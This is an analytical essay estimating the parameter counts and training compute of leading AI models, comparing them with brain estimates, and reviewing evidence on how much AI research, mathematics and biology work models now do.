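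OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million parameters. GPT-3, released two years later, had 175 billion, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, had about 1.8 trillion, according to Erdil. The GPT-4 figure comes from leaks that OpenAI has never confirmed.

If that growth had continued, the leading models of late 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion parameters. But Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. The trend toward smaller models was clearer among open-weight models, because their sizes are public. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both did better than the original GPT-4 across a range of tests.

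The cost of serving users was a major reason for the change. Training takes three times as much compute per token as running the model, so total compute for serving exceeds that for training once users have processed more than three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches that point after 45 trillion, which would take 90 days if 100 million people each used 5,000 tokens a day. After that, a developer saves more by making the model smaller than by making its training cheaper.

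Erdil gives several other causes. The Chinchilla results had led developers to train smaller models on more text. Developers had also learned to distil large models into smaller ones, which Erdil thinks is how OpenAI and Anthropic made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Long reasoning gave them another reason to keep models small, because a model that writes ten hidden tokens for every token the user sees has to be cheap and fast to run. Developers had also begun to use compute to generate better training text, which improves a model without adding parameters.

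The memory of the available chips also limited model size. A standard server of the time had eight Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in all. As a rule of thumb, about half of that can hold parameters, because the server also has to store intermediate results for every user's text. That half holds 320 billion parameters at 8 bits each, or 640 billion at 4 bits. A developer can spread a larger model over several servers, but it will be slower and more expensive to run because data moves much more slowly between servers than within one. At 1.8 trillion parameters, GPT-4 would have needed several such servers.

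OpenAI tried a much larger model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, but it disappointed many users. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 for pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months, and the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments.

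Reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to improve models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 on an index of test results that Anthropic uses internally, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite being better at predicting text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses, but they scored 130, 133 and 140.

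### How outsiders estimate the size of a closed model

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders estimate them from speed, price and hardware.

A model's speed is a clue to its size because chips have to read its parameters from memory for each new token. One reading can serve many users at once, but sharing it doesn't make it faster. In a mixture-of-experts model, different users' tokens need different experts, so the chips in a busy server read nearly all the experts at every step. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second. If 320 gigabytes of parameters are spread over eight H100s, each chip reads its 40 gigabytes in about 12 milliseconds. Each user then gets at most about 84 tokens a second, unless the software uses a shortcut such as having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together.

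Price is a second clue to a model's size, because it limits how much chip time a developer can use for each token. Erdil assumed that an hour on an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, costs $3. OpenAI charged $10 for a million tokens of GPT-4o's output, which would pay for 12,000 seconds on one chip. To break even on output alone, each chip would have to produce at least 83 tokens a second across all its users.

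Erdil then used an Epoch AI model of serving costs to estimate how small a version of GPT-4 would have to be to run at GPT-4o's speed and price. He got about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters. He warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knows its profit margin. His figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more of a guess.

The next table compares those estimates with two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose sizes are public. The prices come from Erdil, *Kimi K3* and Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

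| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second for each user | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | – | about 1.8 trillion (leaked) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | up to 55 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 | about 400 billion (estimate) |
| GPT-4o | $10 | 100 to 150 | about 200 billion (estimate) |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | – | 2.8 trillion (published) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $10 | – | 2.8 trillion (published) |

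Kimi K3 costs the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but has seven times as many parameters as Erdil estimated for Sonnet. K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3 and costs a third less. A faster version, K3.1 Pro Highspeed, has the same abilities and produces tokens two to three times as quickly, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Applying Erdil's 2024 figures to today's prices would therefore greatly underestimate the total size of some models.

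K3 can be so cheap for its size because it uses only 104 billion parameters for each token and stores most of its parameters in about 4 bits each. The model takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more chips, so each chip has only about 22 gigabytes to read, just over half as much as in the example with eight H100s. Price and speed still give some indication of a model's active parameters, but they are a much weaker guide to its total parameters than they were in 2024.

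### The return to trillions

Larger groups of closely connected chips made very large models practical again. Nvidia's GB200 rack connects 72 chips to work much like a single server, with about 14 terabytes of memory. Half of that memory can hold 14 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, more than 20 times as many as the older eight-chip server could hold. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicted that these racks would make it easy to serve models with many trillions of parameters in 2026. Most available hardware would still be inefficient for models with tens of trillions, except for the latest TPUs, Google's own chips, which Google and Anthropic were installing.

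How soon a company can serve a larger model depends on its number of users as well as its hardware. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argues that Elon Musk's company xAI could serve a model with 6 trillion parameters earlier than OpenAI because it had fewer users and so needed fewer of the new racks.

Open-weight models have returned to trillions of parameters, according to their published sizes. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a trillion total parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Alibaba passed a trillion in September 2025, and DeepSeek launched its first model of that size, V4, in April 2026 (Chang, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, 2026). Kimi K3 followed in July with 2.8 trillion, and Mistral's Large 4 in October with about a trillion.

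K3 has 2.7 times as many total parameters as K2 and 3.2 times as many active ones. K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3, but Moonshot improved it by using much more compute for training after pretraining. Its score on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks rose from 56% to 61%.

The evidence on the size of closed models is weaker. Chang reports that outsiders estimate Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, at trillions of parameters. In April 2026 Musk put Claude Sonnet at about 1 trillion and Claude Opus at about 5 trillion. Musk runs a competitor, xAI, and gave no evidence, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed either number. He is better placed to know the size of xAI's own Grok 4.20, which he put at 500 billion. Before OpenAI released GPT-6, it was rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters, but no known source supports this.

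OpenAI has published the pretraining losses of its models, which give an indirect clue to their size. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the loss changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, but improved markedly from GPT-5.3 onwards. A return to larger models could explain this, but so could better data or training methods. A change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens may also have distorted the older figures.

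### What training compute reveals about size

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, which helps to narrow the range (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Radar Digital reports that the models below that threshold include some that set new performance records. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude and that some models used far less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

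Anthropic had made a similar statement in early 2025, when it told the researcher Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (note reproduced in Willison, 2025). It added that future models would be much bigger.

For a given amount of training text, a limit on training compute also limits the number of active parameters. With 10^26 FLOP and 20 trillion training tokens, a model can have at most about 830 billion active parameters. With 50 trillion tokens, the maximum is about 330 billion.

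The limit on total parameters is much looser. A model with 330 billion active parameters and the same ratio of total to active parameters as Kimi K3 would have about 9 trillion in total. Kaplan's disclosure is therefore compatible with Musk's figure of 5 trillion for Opus but doesn't confirm it. Because the disclosure covers "most" models, Anthropic's largest could also have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

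The disclosure also shows that available hardware is a poor guide to the size of training runs. A cluster of 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of its peak speed can do about 1.3×10^27 FLOP with 8-bit numbers. The leading companies had clusters of roughly that power by late 2025, so a forecast based on hardware would have predicted a training run more than ten times as large as those for most of the 2026 Claude models.

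Projections for later years need the same caution. Suppose that in 2028 a developer uses 2×10^28 FLOP to train a model on 200 trillion tokens of distinct text, images and video, going through them about twice. That is enough compute for about 8 trillion active parameters. If the model used one parameter in 30 for each token, it would have about 240 trillion in total, close to Cotra's 3×10^14. The racks that Nvidia plans for that period should have at least 110 terabytes of memory each, so three could hold the model.

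It is unclear whether anyone would want to pay for such a model. Erdil calculated that a version of GPT-4 with 100 trillion parameters would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens on 2024 hardware. A sparser model on newer chips would be much cheaper, but he guessed that most customers would still do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer. He gave about a 60% chance that leading models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after the next generation, but stressed that such guesses were speculative.

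### The three comparisons with the brain

The table below compares current models with low, central and high estimates for the brain. The estimates are 10^14, 3×10^14 and 10^15 synapses; 10^13, 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s; and 10^22, 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP over a lifetime.

| Model | Its figure | Against the low brain estimate | Against the central estimate | Against the high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
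| **Parameters against synapses** | | | | |
| Kimi K3, total | 2.8×10^12 | 36 times fewer | 110 times fewer | 360 times fewer |
| Kimi K3, active | 1.04×10^11 | 960 times fewer | 2,900 times fewer | 9,600 times fewer |
| A model with 10 trillion parameters | 10^13 | 10 times fewer | 30 times fewer | 100 times fewer |
| **FLOP/s against the brain's FLOP/s** | | | | |
| One copy of Kimi K3 writing 100 tokens a second | 2.1×10^13 | 2 times more | 48 times less | 4,800 times less |
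| **Training compute against a lifetime** | | | | |
| Kimi K2 | 3×10^24 | 300 times more | 3 times more | 33 times less |
| A model trained with 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | 10,000 times more | 100 times more | equal |

The training compute estimate for Kimi K2 is six times the product of its 32 billion active parameters and its 15.5 trillion training tokens. Moonshot has published both numbers, so this estimate is much more reliable than most.

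The parameter comparison gives the most consistent result. Leading models have an estimated 1 to 10 trillion total parameters, roughly 10 to 1,000 times fewer than the human brain has synapses. The meaning of this gap is less certain, because a synapse may do either more or less work than a parameter.

At the central estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, one copy of K3 does about 2% as much arithmetic per second as a brain, but at the low estimate it does twice as much. The comparison also depends on what K3 is doing, because it writes one token at a time but can read many at once. If it read a long document at 10,000 tokens a second, it would use about 2×10^15 FLOP/s, twice the central estimate for the brain.

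Training compute can also be more or less than a human brain's lifetime of computation, depending on the estimate used for the brain. At the central estimate, the leading models are already well above a lifetime. GPT-3 was trained with about 3×10^23 FLOP, or about a third of a lifetime at the same estimate.

A model with far fewer parameters than a brain has synapses can still use more compute in training than a brain does in 32 years, because it processes far more text than a person does. Reading Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens at five tokens per second would take a person about 100,000 years without a break. The model may learn much less from each sentence than a person does, so its extra training compute doesn't mean that it has learned more.

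Each comparison is relevant to a different claim. Training compute matters for predicting when someone will be able to afford to train a model that can do research. The amount of computation a human brain does in a lifetime would be a good guide to the compute required only if models learned as efficiently as people do. Cotra assumed they would not, and even her estimate for the shortest horizon, about 10^31 FLOP, is 100,000 times the limit that Kaplan gave for most of the 2026 Claude models.

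The number of FLOP/s a set of chips can perform helps determine how many automated researchers it could run, and so how quickly research might speed up once a suitable model exists. It is little guide to whether a model is good enough to automate research, because the same model can run slowly or quickly.

Parameter count is the right measure for testing the claim that research needs a model as large as a brain. Even K3's total parameter count, the measure that puts it closest to the brain in size, is well below the low estimate for synapses. If a model of K3's size could replace researchers, the claim would therefore be false, whichever synapse estimate is right.

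## How much research work these models now do

Nobody has measured what share of all research AI now does. The best figures are for AI research, because the companies that build the models track how their own staff use them. In mathematics and biology, the evidence is mostly a few discoveries, which show that AI can do particular pieces of research but not how much of a field's ordinary work it does.

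### What it means for Claude to lead a task

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. It introduced the measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5 and is described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At AL0, AI plays no part in a task. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large portions of the task while a person directs it closely. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it works alone, from spotting the problem to putting the solution into use.

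To build the index, Anthropic collected records of its staff's work, including office chat messages, and had its own models rate how far Claude had automated that work. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher, which includes the work Claude led. Anthropic found no area of the work at AL5.

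Leading a task therefore doesn't mean making all the decisions. A researcher might ask Claude why a training run has slowed down, and Claude might find the cause and propose a fix. Claude has then done most of the work, but the researcher chose the problem and decides whether to accept the fix. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 sessions of its coding tool, Claude Code. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject.

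The 26% could easily be wrong. A model may be too generous when it rates work that another copy of itself did. Work records also show code changes but usually not time spent thinking about a problem. If the index misses much of that thinking, it overstates Claude's share. These errors are less likely to explain the rise since February, provided Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

Even if the figure is right and Claude leads 26% of the work, doing that work instantly would make research only about 1.35 times as fast, assuming the rest took as long as before. Any larger gain would have to come from the tasks that people and Claude do together.

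### Why the amount of code is a poor guide

Claude's share of the code is much higher than its share of the research. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also said that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

For the second quarter, Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase in lines of code over the 2021–2024 average. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that even this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The two figures use different baselines, but the jump between them is still far too large for engineers' real output to have changed that much in one quarter.

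Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks the code figures are still informative. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line of code was as good as before and no wordier, and applied several standard economic models to the eightfold increase in code. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The assumption about the code is the weak point, because an AI model can easily write long, repetitive code.

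Faster researchers also don't speed up AI progress by the same factor. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated in early 2026 that AI made engineers about 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour that goes into better algorithms, and testing those algorithms also takes computing power. Better algorithms accounted for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and more training compute and data accounted for the rest. These estimates are now out of date, but overall progress still speeds up less than engineering does.

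### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure progress itself in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including test scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and training compute, staff surveys, and figures for spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, according to long extracts reprinted by Mowshowitz. In a few cases Anthropic withheld data that it considered too sensitive. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

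METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR was very unsure of this number and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's ability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7 times. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of those models finished training between July and October.

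METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It credits about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it is very unsure of this figure too. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is more than the 1.35 times that the tasks Claude led in August could account for. The difference fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and much less by contributing on its own. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

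Staff gave far higher estimates of their own productivity in informal Slack polls, where those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

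Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they have become difficult to run. METR (2026) began one in August 2025 with 57 open-source developers. Among the 47 who hadn't taken part in its previous study, the measured speed-up from AI was only 4%, and the confidence interval included zero. METR still thinks AI probably made developers faster. Its sample left out some developers and tasks for which the speed-up may have been much larger.

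Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning about Anthropic. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to cut a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, gave the same reason to a House of Commons committee in December. White (2026) declined to hand over the unredacted report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but this adds little independent support because the company also supplied the data.

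The restriction to "well-specified tasks" matters because the index consists largely of tasks with a clear goal and a checkable answer, and models may be improving faster at those than at research in general. For example, a model's skill at fixing faults could start improving twice as fast while its skill at deciding which faults matter improves no faster than before. METR says it is even less certain how the acceleration carries over to broader and vaguer tasks. It also warns that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But METR has also seen signs that some growth rates have risen further, and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's practical usefulness grew.

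Cotra, who made the 2020 estimate of 3×10^14 parameters, now works at METR. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. That threshold concerns the speed of research and doesn't require AI to replace researchers.

### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

If people mostly decide what to do and AI mostly decides how, the next thing to test is how well AI can decide what to do. Researchers often call this skill "research taste", and two tests of it from 2026 gave very different results.

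In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models eight problems in AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious instructions. Each model proposed an experiment, a coding agent ran it and returned the results, and the model chose the next experiment. Every model used the same coding agent, so differences in coding ability didn't affect the scores. They compared the models with the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 experts, who had worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia.

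Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with less than half the computing power for experiments, making it 2.3 times as efficient. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt, according to Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026). The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (estimated range 1.7 to five months), compared with every 14 months before then.

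The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months, with no sign of the same acceleration. The models have therefore become much better at avoiding wasted experiments but have improved less at finding solutions that people would miss. The problems also gave quick results, and the experts may have been less skilled than the most experienced researchers.

In the second test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models compared proposals for AI safety research. Experts had labelled the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, while people would agree an estimated 77% of the time. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored close to chance and one scored below it.

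A score of 60% on only 92 pairs is weak evidence of skill. That is about 55 right answers, and random guessing would get at least that many about 4% of the time. Since 60% was the best score among several models, much of it could be luck. The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to explain by luck.

Much of the difference between the two tests probably comes from feedback. In *TasteVal*, a model that picks a bad experiment sees the result and can try something else. In *TASTE*, it sees only the text of two proposals and has to predict which would be more worthwhile. *TasteVal* also supplies the problem and a way to score progress on it, whereas judging a proposal includes judging whether its problem is worth solving.

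The first skill is easier to train, because an experiment with a measurable result provides a reward for reinforcement learning. There is no automatic way to score whether a research programme was a good idea, and it may not be clear for years, so *TASTE* uses experts' opinions as its labels. If people agree with those labels only 77% of the time, a model could lose some points for being right when the experts were wrong, but that wouldn't explain scores near chance.

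In an internal experiment, Anthropic tested a skill between these two by having Claude choose the next step in real research sessions that had reached a difficult point. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing the next step in a project that someone else has set up is closer to what *TasteVal* tests, and the models are improving quickly at it too.

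### Mathematics

AI's most striking research successes have been in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, but says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

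The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No person could have read it all in a reasonable time, but Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with computer checks.

OpenAI relied more on the number of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, or about a century of running time in total. In September they proved that the equations can "blow up", or produce infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

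These numbers may understate how much people contributed to that proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a plan whose central idea came from people. Buckmaster and Alpöge later proved, with heavy use of AI, that blowup can happen even without an outside force.

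Mowshowitz's *AI #189* reports that in autumn 2026, OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing by its "Pro" system on each. That is little enough computing that a mathematician can try AI on a problem before starting to work on it.

There is still no figure for the share of mathematical work that AI does. In all these cases, people had already posed the question, often long ago, and a proof is either correct or not. Mathematicians also invent concepts and decide which questions to ask, and the solved problems are little evidence of how well AI can do this. But many people expected proving hard theorems to be the part of the job that required the most ability, and AI can now do it at the highest level, at least with some human guidance.

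### Biology and the pace of the laboratory

In biology, AI can search existing data quickly, but finding out what a discovery means usually takes physical experiments. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, roughly the number of hours one person works in ten years.

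Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more closely than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

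If Mestre is right about the guidance, people chose where the agents searched, much as they did in Anthropic's own research. The finding would still be real, but it would be weaker evidence that AI can choose a promising question in biology.

The search that found the enzyme system took less than a day, but when CNN reported on it weeks later, in early October, nobody knew what the system did. To find out, someone has to make the enzymes, put them into cells or test tubes, and see what happens. More agents can suggest better tests, but they can't make the cells grow faster.

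This puts a low limit on how much AI can speed up laboratory science by thinking faster. Suppose a project takes a year, with three months of reading, planning and analysis and nine months of experiments. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take nine months, so it would go only a third faster. AI could help more by choosing better experiments, so that fewer are needed. If Opus 5.5 were as efficient in this project as it was in *TasteVal*, the nine months of experiments would shrink to about four. But the experiments in *TasteVal* all ran on computers and gave quick results, while a biologist often has much noisier data and far fewer chances to try again.

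AI can therefore take over much of the research labour in laboratory science, or all of it as in this example, while hardly speeding up the science. The share of laboratory scientists' thinking that AI now does is very uncertain, because neither Anthropic's index nor METR's assessment covers this kind of work, and the enzyme finding is only one case.

### Whole projects for paying clients

Most of these measures concern single tasks or unusual achievements. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring ordinary professional work. It gives agents real projects that clients paid freelancers to do, and counts how often an agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The agent must deliver finished work, so it can't score well by doing 90% of each project.

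The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra completed about 21% each.

The gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 shows how quickly such a measure can change and how much it depends on which model people use. Even the best agent fell short of the professional on nearly three projects in five. A company that used that agent for every project would still need people to check the results and redo most of the work, which could take up much of the time saved.

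The index is only indirect evidence about research. Freelance clients know what they want and can describe it in a brief, while a research team often finds out halfway through that it has been working on the wrong problem. Engineering is probably closer to freelance work, since an engineer usually starts from a specification.

### The three thresholds

The lowest threshold is helping researchers who still run every project. AI has clearly passed it in AI research and mathematics, and the enzyme search suggests that AI has also done so in at least the part of biology that works with existing data.

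Anthropic's AI research has probably reached the middle threshold, at which AI does a large share of researchers' tasks. Claude writes most of the code and takes a substantial part in over 90% of the work, while people mostly set directions and check results. Claude leads about a quarter of the tasks, so someone who counted only those might disagree that the threshold has been reached. Other research groups are likely to be some way behind, because Anthropic has unreleased models, unusually skilled users and about 30,000 agents running at any one time. In mathematics, AI can do tasks at the level this threshold requires, but nobody has shown that it does most of the field's work.

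No field has reached the highest threshold, at which AI replaces researchers entirely. Anthropic rated none of its AI research as fully autonomous. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

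Models with far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses can meet the lowest threshold. Open-weight models of known size can already write and repair software, and the largest of them, Kimi K3, has 1/36 as many parameters as the low estimate for the number of synapses in the brain.

The middle threshold is harder to connect to a size, because all the evidence for it comes from closed models. Still, the limit of 10^26 FLOP that Kaplan gave for most of the 2026 Claude models makes a brain-sized Claude unlikely. That limit allows 830 billion active parameters if a model is trained on 20 trillion tokens. A model with 10^14 parameters in total, the low estimate for the number of synapses in the brain, would then use only one in 120 of them for each token. Kimi K3 uses one in 27, and the sparsest models that Sarkar and colleagues tested used about one in 50. At 4 bits each, 10^14 parameters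 would also take up 50 terabytes, or half the memory of about seven of Nvidia's GB200 racks.

METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This also means a sudden jump in active parameters can't explain it, unless Anthropic cut the amount of training text. Total parameters could still have grown faster if Anthropic added experts.

The models could still be very large. Kaplan's limit may not apply to the unreleased models that Anthropic's researchers use, and OpenAI has given no such limit for the models behind its mathematical results. If Anthropic reported that the models its staff were using in August 2026 had fewer than 10^14 total parameters, that would show that AI can take on a large share of research tasks without being as large as a brain.

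## Whether the remaining research work needs a larger model

AI cannot yet replace researchers, partly because it struggles with work that offers little to learn from, such as choosing between untested ideas or entering a field too new to have much literature. People can do this work, and their brains have far more synapses than any leading model is known to have parameters. The best remaining argument for brain-scale models is that people can learn from so little because their brains are so large.

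### Many connections, little experience

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that an average person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million by adulthood. Even at the low estimate of 10^14 synapses, a brain has 500,000 synapses for each of those words. Kimi K2, by contrast, has about 15 training tokens for each parameter, close to the 20 recommended on the basis of the Chinchilla results.

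Patel estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as many as a person encounters. Counting sights and sounds might bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people who are blind or deaf are just as intelligent as anyone else, so Patel doubts that this extra input matters much.

Models still learn slowly even after training on all that text. An experienced programmer can learn a new language from one teacher. To teach a model an office skill, companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and scoring rules, and the model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. Companies can afford this for common skills because every copy of the model can use what it learned, but a new research field may not have hundreds of experts to hire.

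### Gwern's case for very large networks

The independent writer Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, proposes that people generalize well because their brains are very large compared with the amount of data they learn from. Gwern thinks ordinary training leads a model to the nearest solution that works, which is mostly memorized details and shortcuts that help with familiar questions but fail on unusual ones.

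The proposal builds on an effect called grokking. A small network learning arithmetic first memorizes its practice problems and gets new ones wrong. If training continues long enough, with a penalty that keeps the parameters small, the network sometimes switches to a method that also solves new problems. Gwern suggests causing this switch in a language model by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, which would "catapult" the model out of its memorized solution. This should be easier in a very large network because it has more routes from one solution to another.

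Gwern's model would have more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, and would learn from only about 100 million words. The larger figure is a loose extrapolation from a theory that image-recognition networks are easy to fool with tiny changes to a picture because they have at least 100 times too few parameters. Gwern applies a similar factor to GPT-4, assuming it has roughly a trillion parameters. Gwern would prefer a dense model because he suspects that a mixture-of-experts design would lose some of the benefit of size.

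A leading company probably has enough compute to try this. Training a model with 100 trillion parameters on one pass through 100 million words, or about 130 million tokens, would take about 8×10^22 FLOP. A thousand passes would take about 8×10^25, which is within the limit Kaplan gave for most of the 2026 Claude models. Memory would be a bigger obstacle, because the parameters alone, at 16 bits each, would fill the memory of about 15 Nvidia GB200 racks.

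Gwern knows of essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, so the idea is untested at the relevant size. Gwern suggests starting with small models and arithmetic, to see whether this kind of training makes errors on the hardest problems fall faster as models grow. In *Scaling hypothesis 2*, a discussion of the essay, one critic argues that a network doesn't need to be huge or to memorize first, because well-chosen penalties can lead it smoothly to a general solution.

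Even if Gwern is right, the model that does the research could be much smaller than the one developers train. Gwern expects that developers could remove most of the parameters once training has found the general solution. The hypothesis therefore supports the claim that someone must train a brain-sized model, but gives much less support to the claim that an automated researcher must be that large when it runs.

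### How much text a larger model saves

Larger models do learn more from each token, and the corrected Chinchilla formula estimates how much more. The table shows how much text models of different sizes would need to reach a loss of 1.878, the loss of a trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Compared with a person's 200 million words |
|---|---|---|
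| 10^12 | 20 trillion | 100,000 times as many |
| 10^13 | 5.3 trillion | 26,000 times as many |
| 3×10^14 | 3.1 trillion | 15,000 times as many |
| Unlimited | 2.5 trillion | 13,000 times as many |

A brain-sized model would need about a sixth as much text as the trillion-parameter one, and making it larger still would hardly reduce that amount further. Patel makes the same argument with the original constants. Patel finds that even infinitely many parameters would reduce the text needed only about tenfold, and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

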